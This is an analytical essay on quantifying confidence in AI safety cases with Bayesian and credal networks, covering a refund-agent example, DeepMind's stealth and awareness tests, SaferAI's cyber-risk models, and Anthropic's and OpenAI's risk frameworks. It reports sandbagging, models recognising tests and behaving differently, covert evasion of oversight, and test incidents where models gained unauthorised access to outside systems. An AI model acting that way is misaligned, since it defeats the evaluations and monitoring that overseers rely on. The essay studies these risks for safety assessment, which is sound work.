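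The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was too small to count as severe harm. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a model could deliberately sabotage a company without being caught. But DeepMind's argument relied on the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and CrowdStrike is good evidence against that claim.

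The reviewers then asked how strongly the test results supported the claims. Two of them used confirmation measures, a family of scores for the strength of evidence that includes the likelihood ratio. They decided not to report numerical estimates, because the probabilities were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured. They used verbal ratings instead:

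| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the awareness that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The tests of awareness overlapped heavily. In nine of the eleven, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. If each test had the likelihood ratio of the shop's test, about 2.07, eleven independent passes would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by about 2,900, and three would multiply them by about 9.

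The results also had more than one explanation. A model might leave a configuration file alone because it did not understand its situation, was bad at using the tools, or was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). DeepMind had acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

The two reviewers who tried the confirmation measures found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". Robin Bloomfield co-wrote the paper and helped develop the method, so the verdict is unlikely to come from hostility to it. The verdict reflects only two people's experience with one safety case, but it is a warning for anyone building a network, because the network's tables require the probabilities that these reviewers declined to estimate.

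### Factors missing from the graph

The reviewers also found routes to harm that the safety case did not cover. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent too much access, and a careless code reviewer might then approve a change that brings down a cloud service. This requires neither stealth nor awareness from the model. The reviewers' diagram of a deployed system has eleven components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and human approvers, but DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

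The shop's network has a similar gap, because it has no node for an employee who accidentally removes the £200 limit. Changing the probabilities in the existing tables will not reveal this. Jackson and colleagues explain that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, an assumption that does not suit general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. They describe a more systematic search that traces what harm each of a system's abilities, knowledge and access could lead to, then works backwards from possible harms to what would enable them. This search should find more of the missing factors, but nobody can show that it has found them all.

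One response is to add a node for "something else". Suppose there is a probability u that some unlisted problem makes the agent's use unacceptable, whatever the other nodes say. Then:

P(acceptable) = (1 − u) × P(acceptable according to the original network)

After a pass, the original network gives 91.1%. This falls to 90.2% if u is 1% and to 86.5% if u is 5%. With u at 5%, favourable evidence about the other nodes can never raise the answer above 95%. The node is useful because it makes this limit visible, whereas leaving it out amounts to setting u to zero.

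It is hard to choose u. OpenAI's study found one new kind of misalignment, calculator hacking, across four deployments. Starting from a uniform prior, that gives a chance of (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%, that the next deployment will reveal another. But a new kind of misalignment may not be harmful enough to make the top-level claim false, and four deployments of one product are very little evidence. A developer who wants a favourable answer can always argue for a smaller u.

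A "something else" node works best where each failure can do only limited harm. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new misaligned behaviour at or above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, the lowest rate they expected to detect. If the shop could run a search that sensitive and found nothing, any unlisted kind of wrongful refund would probably happen no more than about three times in 90 days and cost at most £600. The shop could then justify a small u for its claim about refunds. The same search would offer little reassurance if a single failure could be disastrous, such as an agent publishing every customer's bank details.

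### What ranges and better tests can recover

An unknown entry does not make the whole network useless, because sensitivity analysis can still show how much it matters. If r is the proportion of unsafe agents that recognise the test and pass because of it:

P(safe | pass) = 83,125 / (88,875 + 6,750r)

This is 93.5% when r is 0 and 86.9% when r is 1. For acceptable use, the range is 85.8% to 91.1%. A shop that requires 80% could ignore the question of recognition, and one that requires 95% would have to reject the agent or find other evidence. A shop needs to know more about r only if its requirement falls inside the range.

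The range is narrow mainly because the shop was already 87.5% confident before the test. With a prior of 50%, the same values of r would give a range of 49% to 67%. A narrow range can therefore mean that the test hardly matters, in which case the assessor should check the reasons for the prior.

To narrow the range, the shop needs a test designed to measure or remove the particular doubt. OpenAI's simulation does this for the doubt about whether an agent recognises that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests. The first two figures are nearly equal. If an agent suspects a test equally often in the simulation and in use, any good behaviour caused by suspicion should be about as common in both.

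This is harder for agents that use tools, since the simulation has to imitate the tools too. OpenAI used one model to simulate the tools in coding sessions and another to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. At first, the second model misidentified the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model more information, such as the original files and records of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the rate that guessing would produce.

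Outsiders do not have access to a developer's private chat data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider whether public data could replace it. In OpenAI's comparison, forecasts from WildChat, a public collection, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. Though less accurate, the WildChat forecasts are still useful to an independent reviewer.

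Researchers can also check a method on a model whose behaviour they already know. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The shop could do something simpler with its planted faults. It could build agents that break the refund rules only when a conversation looks real, then count how many its tests catch.

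Simulated conversations are least helpful for rare failures. OpenAI says its method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on deliberately difficult tests for rare but severe risks. Those tests need unusual situations, which can make them easier for a model to recognise as tests. The shop can get a fairly reliable likelihood ratio for common mistakes, but it may have to use a wide range for rare and costly ones.

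## What have the networks and risk models built for AI shown so far?

The refund agent's network is an invented example. Real networks and risk models for AI are few and recent, and some have factors that are much easier to measure than others.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's 2025 network models one of the easier cases, an automated parking system. They derived the network from fault trees. While the car is in use, the network uses current conditions to update the estimate of how reliably the system detects obstacles. Sensors can establish which conditions apply, because conditions such as fog have measurable limits. Engineers can also measure many of the probabilities, for example by simulating the same car park with and without fog and counting the obstacles that the system misses. But the network covers only one function of one machine, and it can't allow for a condition that the fault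 trees left out.

Modelling what people might do with a general-purpose AI is much harder. Nobody can directly measure how much a language model helps criminals, and the number of criminals and their plans are mostly hidden. Both leading proposals started with cyberattacks, where there are at least some records of past incidents.

### A network for phishing

In a paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to estimate whether AI has pushed a risk past an agreed limit. Their case study is phishing, in which attackers send messages that seem to come from a trusted source to steal information or money. They gathered evidence on whether AI makes these messages more convincing, helps attackers choose and research targets, automates the work, and increases the number of attacks.

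Some of the evidence comes from experiments. Heiding and colleagues automated both researching phishing targets and contacting them, and got a click rate of 54%. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. Begou and colleagues had a language model build fake websites. A basic page took 29 seconds on average, but only 31.25% of attempts worked.

As an illustration, Jackson and colleagues then drew a small Bayesian network whose outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its nodes include the AI's mastery of language and the company's email filter. They call their small networks "toy" models, and they don't report testing this one against real attacks or calculating how the outcome changes when the AI improves.

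The measured click rates allow a rough version of that calculation. Let f be the share of phishing emails that get past the filter, and p the probability that the attacker has an AI as good as the one in the experiment. Then:

P(employee clicks) = f × [0.54p + 0.12(1 − p)]

Suppose f is 10% and p is 20%, both invented figures. The chance that an employee clicks is then 2.0% per email. If p rises to 80%, the chance rises to 4.6%. To bring it back to 2.0%, the filter would have to let through only 4.5% of phishing emails instead of 10%. A network like this can therefore show how much a defence must improve to offset a better AI.

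Even in this small example, the experiment measured clicks, while the network's outcome is opening an email, and some people open an email without clicking on anything. Someone has to convert clicks into opens, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

Historical data are also hard to use. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's quarterly count of phishing attacks rose about fourfold, from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the second quarter of 2025. But the period begins more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the increase, and the totals do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products.

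Such estimates can go out of date quickly. In 2022, Lohn and Jackson modelled the effect of AI on cyber threats. In their model, AI matched human experts at phishing, with a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. By 2024, Heiding and colleagues reported that AI had matched the experts, with a click rate of 54%. Click rates depend heavily on who receives the messages, so the 54% is not a fair test of the model's 30%.

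### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI has gone further and produced estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes nine models, each for a different kind of attack, such as ransomware or infrastructure disruption. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the nine. The attackers range from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies.

Each model combines four factors:

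expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

An attack's chance of success depends on a sequence of steps. SaferAI took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access to a network and running malicious code on it. SaferAI represents each sequence as a simple Bayesian network.

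The researchers first estimated every factor for attackers who use little or no AI, based on threat reports and past cases, and one expert reviewed each of these baselines. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether an AI can find security flaws of the kind that companies pay outsiders to report. A program then drew a value for every factor from the resulting ranges, calculated the total damage, and repeated this many times to get a range of totals.

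An invented example shows how modest changes add up:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $23.8 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than doubles.

In seven of SaferAI's nine models, the best AI systems at the time of the study increased the estimated damage. An AI that could solve every benchmark task would increase it considerably further. All four factors contributed, and none was the main cause in every scenario. Neither unskilled nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. AI seemed to help most with gaining access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, although the estimates varied a lot within each tactic.

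The count of seven out of nine makes these results look more solid than they are. The panel of nine human experts covered only one scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI used language models playing experts, and one human checked their estimates for implausible values. In the scenario that both panels assessed, the simulated experts estimated less damage than the humans did, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts were also more certain, especially about the most capable AI. If the humans were right, the other eight risk models underestimate the danger most for the strongest systems. But nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, and SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions for now.

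When a developer releases a new AI system, someone can run the benchmarks and get a new estimate without reconvening the experts. This stops working once an AI solves every task, because the model then gives the same estimate for that system and any stronger successor.

Risk models also need information that benchmarks don't provide. Jackson and colleagues explain in their workshop report that evaluations are good at showing that an ability exists, but not at showing how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. Risk modellers ask experts to estimate these instead, so the experts' judgement has to make up for some of the weaknesses of the evaluations.

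### Two ways to model the same risk

The workshop report compares SaferAI's approach, which it calls scenario-based, with the network proposed for the phishing case. Several of its authors built one or the other, so its criticisms come partly from insiders.

| | Scenario-based estimate | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One kind of attack, step by step | The factors that together determine whether a risk is too high |
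| Result | A range for the damage per year | The probability that the risk has crossed a limit |
| Main use | Finding the steps where a safeguard would help most | Triggering a response, such as an audit or a pause |
| Main difficulty | Harm from scenarios that nobody modelled | Probability tables that grow quickly, and feedback loops that the graph cannot contain |

SaferAI's scenarios and the threshold networks are both Bayesian networks, and they differ in emphasis. Someone could use SaferAI's range for yearly damage to calculate the probability that damage exceeds a limit, and a threshold network could include the steps of an attack.

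Both approaches have to account for factors that rise and fall together. In the invented example, suppose that each of the four estimates with AI has a 90% range from half to twice its value. If the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel out, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction, which puts yearly damage between $6 million and $95 million. If all four estimates are too high or too low together, the total is uncertain by a factor of 16, and the range widens to between $1.5 million and $380 million.

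Most current models assume that the factors are independent, which gives the narrower range. SaferAI's method partly avoids this problem by using one expert's answers throughout each run of the simulation. Its estimates also all depend on the same benchmark scores, so a more capable AI can raise several factors at once. Neither feature helps if all the experts make the same mistake. Adding more links between factors might help, but Jackson and colleagues warn that each link needs a new number, which may be so uncertain that the model is no better. They see this as a good reason to keep models small.

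Missing scenarios are a bigger problem for a safety case. Participants in the workshop noted that many current methods in effect give a lower limit on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. If nine scenarios already add up to more damage than a regulator would accept, the system is too dangerous whatever a tenth would add. But a safety case has to show that the system is safe, and a low total for nine scenarios doesn't show that.

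Murray and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that nobody can model every scenario, but they choose theirs by systematically combining types of attacker, target and method. They also believe that their ranges and simulations can support high confidence in an overall claim about risk. This seems too strong, because a simulation only carries forward the uncertainty in its inputs and can't widen the result to allow for an attack that isn't in the model. Murray also co-wrote the later workshop report, which is more cautious on this point.

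The workshop prefers using several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give estimates of yearly damage that differ by a factor of ten but still rank two safeguards in the same order by how much damage they would prevent. A decision-maker choosing between the safeguards needs only that ranking. If the rankings also differ, the assumptions that separate the models are worth investigating.

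Combining several models is sensible, but the workshop report's comparison with weather forecasting is weaker than it looks. Forecasters give more weight to models with better records, and they can check those models against the weather every day. Models of AI catastrophes have no such record, so somebody would have to choose the weights by judgement. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they use the same benchmarks and experts, just as ten related tests are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

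### Checking the estimates against events

The usual way to check a risk model is backtesting, which means running it on past data and comparing its predictions with what happened. Murray and colleagues argue for using numbers partly because they make backtesting possible. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures hardly change, its builders know they have to review it. A prediction of "significantly" more damage would be much harder to prove wrong.

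A smaller predicted change is harder to test. If reported losses normally vary by 30% from year to year, one year's figures cannot show whether a predicted rise of 20% was right. Estimates of the damage from cyberattacks also differ widely between sources. The common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part in an attack, even when other sources confirm that it did.

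Researchers are also losing the baseline they need to measure what AI adds, which is how much damage attackers would do without it. As more attackers use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see, fewer attacks will be available for comparison. Workshop participants expected that researchers might eventually have to recruit volunteers and give AI to only some of them.

Even if a model's estimate of total damage were correct, the estimates behind it could be wrong. Damage could double because there are twice as many attackers or because each attack is twice as likely to succeed, and the two cases need different safeguards.

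For the worst risks, there are no events to compare. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how common they are, but the limit is loose. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests, 30 years without an attack would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one every ten years. Most of those years also came before capable AI, so they are weak evidence about the risk now.

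In the cyber-threat paper, Jackson and colleagues recommend a broader set of checks, adapted from psychological testing:

- Experts can judge whether the network seems to measure what it should, although their general approval is not enough by itself.
- Reviewers can check whether the arrows match known patterns of attack, and whether any important factor is missing.
- The results should roughly agree with other measures of the same risk, such as the findings of people hired to attack the system.
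- Given only earlier data, the network should predict later incidents.

Their suggestions for the last check include a case from early 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. But anyone building a network now already knows about this case and may have chosen the nodes with it in mind. A fairer test would be to publish a network, leave it unchanged for a year and then compare it with that year's incidents.

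Some checks don't require outcome data. Besides ordinary sensitivity analysis, the workshop report suggests Shapley values, which divide a result among the factors that produced it. If the same factor ranks as most important whichever experts supply the numbers, the ranking is stable, though Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a stable model can still be wrong.

Testing a risk model one part at a time looks more promising. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by splitting it into smaller events that engineers could observe. Researchers can do something similar for AI with controlled trials, in which some people get help from an AI and others do not. They can compare each trial's result with the matching estimate in the risk model before entering the result in the model.

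The biology trial with 153 novices shows what such a check can reveal. If a risk model had used the median forecast for novices with language models as one step in a chain, that step alone would have made its estimate of the total risk about five times too high. Checking every step this way would be slow, so it would make sense to begin with the steps that affect the total most.

On present evidence, these models mainly organise judgement. No published comparison shows that SaferAI's models or the phishing network can predict how much damage AI will cause. Their most important numbers are expert opinions, simulated opinions or illustrative values. In the one close check, on the biology forecasts, expert opinion did badly.

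Organising judgement is still useful because it shows where people disagree. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the human and simulated experts disagreed mainly about quantities such as the number of attackers, not about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed. If the researchers had asked only for an overall level of risk, they would have seen that the two groups disagreed but not why. Better data on the number of attackers would therefore help more than further debate about whether AI can write malware.

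Participants in the workshop also worried that a large network built on sparse data would give a false sense of accuracy, and some doubted that the extra complexity was worth it. With inputs this uncertain, they thought it more realistic to aim for estimates of the right order of magnitude.

### What a safety case can use

The workshop report treats a risk model as a source of evidence for a safety case, not a replacement for one. A risk model follows events in the order they would happen, from an AI's abilities to the harm, while a safety case is organized around the reasons for believing a claim. The model can supply possible routes to harm, with estimates of how likely and serious they are, and the safety case then has to include an argument that these estimates support deployment.

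In the cyber safety case template, a developer could support the top-level claim with an estimate that the system would add no more than a certain amount to yearly damage. The argument would need at least three further claims: that the scenarios cover most of the risk, that the benchmark scores reflect what attackers could do with the system, and that the experts' estimates are reliable. A reviewer would have reason to doubt the last claim, because SaferAI found that its two panels disagreed.

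Murray and colleagues suggest that a risk model could also support the claim that a developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards. A model can support the claim about estimation, but it can't be evidence that the developer identified every key hazard, because it contains only the hazards its builders thought of. That evidence would have to come from the search for hazards, such as a record of which combinations of attacker, target and method the builders considered and why they rejected the ones they left out.

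A developer deciding which safeguard to build first needs only a rough ranking or a lower limit on the risk. Claiming that a system is safe enough to deploy requires a cautious upper limit, which these models do not yet provide.

A safety case becomes out of date when the risk model it uses does. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing the assumptions behind every number, with the evidence for each, and reviewing the model when something important changes. A new attack method or a much more capable AI would justify a review even if none was scheduled. If the safety case lists the assumptions each claim depends on, the developer can see at once which claims lose support when an assumption fails.

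## Can the resulting probability justify a decision to deploy?

After the shop's agent passes its test, the network gives a 91.1% probability that wrongful refunds will stay within £5,000. To decide whether to deploy the agent, the shop also has to know how much a good agent would save and how much a bad one would cost, and whether it has a better option than deploying now.

Suppose an acceptable agent would save £20,000 in staff time over the 90 days, and an unacceptable one would leave the shop £100,000 worse off on average. (Both figures are inventions.) If p is the probability that the agent is acceptable, then:

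expected gain = p × £20,000 − (1 − p) × £100,000

With p at 91.1%, the expected gain from deploying the agent is about £9,300, and the shop would break even at 83.3%. If a bad agent would cost £300,000, the break-even point would rise to 93.8%, and deploying the same agent with the same test result would lose money on average.

The network cannot provide the £100,000 figure, because its last node records only whether losses exceed £5,000. The shop would need to add states to that node or estimate the size of the loss separately. Even if the expected gain is positive, a shop that would go bankrupt if it lost £100,000 should probably refuse a 9% chance of that loss.

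The shop bears most of its own losses, but when a developer releases a powerful general-purpose model, the developer gets the revenue and other people may suffer the harm. A calculation of the developer's expected gain therefore leaves out much of the harm. This is why regulators often limit the risk itself. The limit is a judgement about what people should have to tolerate, which no network can calculate. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment already grade their requirements by the risk that each item poses. They suggest using numerical confidence to decide how far engineers can relax the evidence for less dangerous items.

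### The risk if the safety case is wrong

A decision-maker who has a limit in mind has to compare it with the total risk, including the risk that the safety case is wrong:

risk = confidence × risk if the case is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in a safety case. If the case is right, the chance of a serious accident during the deployment is 0.0001, and if it is wrong, the chance is 0.1. The overall chance of a serious accident is therefore 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.0051. That is 51 times the chance if the case is right, and 98% of it comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong.

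| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0051 |
| Halve the risk if the case is right | 0.0050 |
| Halve the doubt, to 2.5% | 0.0026 |
| Halve the risk if the case is wrong | 0.0026 |

Making the system safer in the way the argument already describes barely changes the resulting probability. To meet a limit of 0.001, the assessor would need 99.1% confidence, or the developer would have to reduce the risk in the bad case from 10% to 1.8% while confidence stayed at 95%. Spending caps, restricted access and a reliable way to switch the system off could help reduce that risk, provided they don't depend on the same assumptions as the safety case.

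The 0.1 is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A safety case contains reasons to think that a system is safe, and may include little about what would happen if it were not. An assessor with no evidence on this could assume that an accident would then be certain, but that would raise the total risk to about 5%, which few people would accept for anything serious.

### Is another test worth its cost?

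More evidence helps with a decision only if some result would change the decision. This benefit, called the value of information, is the expected gain from deciding after seeing the evidence minus the expected gain from deciding now.

Suppose the shop could pay for a study that would establish whether live conditions will match the tests. The chance of a match in the network is 80%. After a pass, the probability of acceptable use is 93.9% with a match and 79.8% without one. The break-even point is 83.3%, so the shop would deploy only if the study found a match, for an expected gain of £12,670. Its expected gain before the study is therefore 0.8 × £12,670, or about £10,130. Deploying now has an expected gain of £9,290, so the study is worth at most £840.

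The same study would be worth about £2,900 if a bad agent would cost £150,000, but nothing if a bad agent would cost only £40,000, because the shop would then deploy the agent whatever the study found. A real study's results would sometimes be wrong, which would lower its value further.

The shop could learn more cheaply by deploying the agent and reviewing it after nine days, when it would have handled about 10,000 conversations. Suppose losses build up evenly and the review catches half of the unacceptable agents. Each agent it catches would cost the shop £10,000 instead of £100,000.

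| Option | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Keep the agent off the website | £0 |
| Deploy for 90 days without a review | £9,290 |
| Study the conditions, then decide | £10,130, less the cost of the study |
| Deploy, and review after nine days | £13,310, less the cost of the review |

The review is worth about £4,000, nearly five times as much as the study. It works because each refund is small and the shop can stop paying them. It would be worth very little if the agent could do all its damage on the first day.

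### When a range leaves the decision open

All these calculations use a single number for each table entry. A credal network is a Bayesian network in which each entry can be a set of probabilities, usually a range. It produces the lowest and highest results consistent with those sets.

Two entries in the shop's network are especially uncertain. The proportion of unsafe agents that pass because they recognise the test could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the chance that conditions match might be between 50% and 90%.

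| Entries that vary | Acceptable in use after a pass |
|---|---|
| Recognition of the test | 85.8% to 91.1% |
| Match with test conditions | 86.9% to 92.5% |
| Both | 81.6% to 92.5% |

With only one of the two doubts, the whole range of probabilities is above the break-even point of 83.3%, so the shop should deploy. With both, the range includes the break-even point, so deploying without a review could mean anything from an expected loss of £2,100 to an expected gain of £11,000. The network gives no reason to favour either end of that range.

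A cautious shop could base its decision on the low end of the range, much as the conservative method for failure rates uses the worst case, and not deploy. It could also pay for evidence that narrows one of the ranges. But it may not need to do either, because deploying with a review after nine days has an expected gain of between £6,200 and £14,400 before the cost of the review. That option is worth taking anywhere in the range if the review costs less than £6,200.

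Exact calculation becomes very slow in large credal networks, and if assessors enter a cautious range for every probability they are unsure of, the final range may be too wide to rule anything out. Like ordinary Bayesian networks, credal networks also don't account for factors that nobody listed, because the ranges cover only the listed ones.

### The claims in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 has much of the structure of a safety case, but it uses verbal likelihoods. Its section on misalignment concentrates on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one, "Model 2", which only Anthropic uses. The argument rests on eight claims:

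| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could get round oversight unnoticed | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment that appears across many kinds of input | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Low |
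| 5 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic's list of threats is good enough | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), sets out how Anthropic combines them. It divides misalignment into known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. For each kind:

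risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then adds up the three results and gets a total of "very low", but it reports "low" because of uncertainty about the argument. Mowshowitz agrees with this caution. He adds that the formula is true by definition, so it helps only if someone can estimate its terms.

A network would need a number for each phrase, but how the claims depend on one another may matter more. For example, four lines of argument support Claim 3, drawing on earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave, the training process, and alignment tests. Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these lines and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall.

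Suppose "unlikely" means 10%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each line started from even odds. If the four lines are independent, they reduce the probability of misalignment to 0.2%. If they overlap completely, the probability is 10%, the same as from the strongest line alone. "Very unlikely" could describe either result, although one is more than forty times the other.

The lines overlap because most of them assume that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment, an assumption that depends on Claim 1. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. In a network, covert capabilities would be a parent of both undiscovered misalignment and safeguard failure.

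Invented figures show the effect of leaving that parent out:

| Covert capabilities | Probability | Chance of undiscovered misalignment | Share of harm that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Strong | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Average | | 3.8% | 17% |

Multiplying the two averages gives an expected harm equal to 0.65% of the harm misalignment could do without safeguards. Calculating each row separately and then adding the results gives 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.78%, nearly three times as much. The row with strong covert capabilities contributes 90% of this higher figure.

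Mowshowitz's objection to Claim 6 is also about a conditional probability. Misalignment that is pervasive and unknown has already escaped detection, so safeguards are less likely to stop it than to stop misalignment in general. However, Anthropic rates Claim 6 as only "somewhat likely".

A network would need another shared parent node for how well Anthropic's monitoring works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which its models might have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The wider search is reassuring, but the first one shows that the network should include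 the probability that a search misses an incident.

The builder should also add a node for whether safeguards are running as documented. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic found in its own protections. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the affected chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in those they read. That is reassuring about this gap, but Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely, and it corrected its February risk report. In a network, the discovery should also lower confidence in safeguards against misalignment, even though it concerned biological weapons.

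Claims 3 and 4 both rely on test results and past experience, so both also depend on whether the models recognise alignment tests and how closely they resemble earlier models. The network could show all of these arrows without any probabilities, and a reviewer would then see how few independent supports the conclusion has.

### What companies and lawmakers require

Other companies' rules for deployment also describe risk in words. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds for cyber risk that companies had published by 2025, and none includes a numerical probability. Microsoft's "high" level applies to a model that gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers with low to medium skills, and Google DeepMind's critical level applies to one that gives "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm at a severe scale. The AI developer Magic came closest to a numerical threshold. One of its criteria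 is that a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people know when they are getting close to one. A recent disagreement between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, supports this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two organisations can argue about whether a rule applies if it requires a model to have crossed the threshold, but if the rule applied as soon as the probability of crossing reached 20%, METR's finding that a crossing was plausible might be enough to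 trigger it.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently" minimised the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026 and began to rewrite its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

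The following month, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main steps:

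- The training team documents its alignment training, its isolation of the model from other systems, and its live monitoring.
- Someone outside that team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws and gives an independent view of the risk. The team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
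- If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing all related runs.

None of these steps needs a calculated probability, but the veto still affects how much confidence a run requires. If three leaders are 97%, 96% and 80% confident and the standard is 90%, their average of 91% would pass, but the third leader can stop the run. The decision therefore depends on the most doubtful leader, which is sensible if that person may have seen something the others missed.

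A developer can also hold back a new model without estimating the probability of catastrophe, for example if the model falls short of a fixed minimum score on alignment tests. A score above the minimum would be much weaker grounds for releasing it.

A company can change its own standards. Mowshowitz expects developers to modify or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for AI research and biological weapons. Legal duties are harder to change, but current ones leave most of the decision to developers.

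Under the EU's code of practice, developers adopt a safety framework and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. In METR's summary of one such framework, the developer compares its risk assessment with a set of risk tiers and adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the assessment is. A credal network, which gives a range of probabilities, could help set the margin, because the developer could compare the unfavourable end of the range with the limit. But developers define the tiers themselves, so the same result can be acceptable under one company's framework and unacceptable under another's.

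California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the catastrophic risks in the Californian law and the systemic risks in the European one. Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and a developer can comply with both without using a Bayesian network.

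### Should a safety case be a gate?

Some people in the AI industry want to make a convincing safety case a condition of deployment. Outside auditors would examine the case, and if they found it unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the system best and profits from it.

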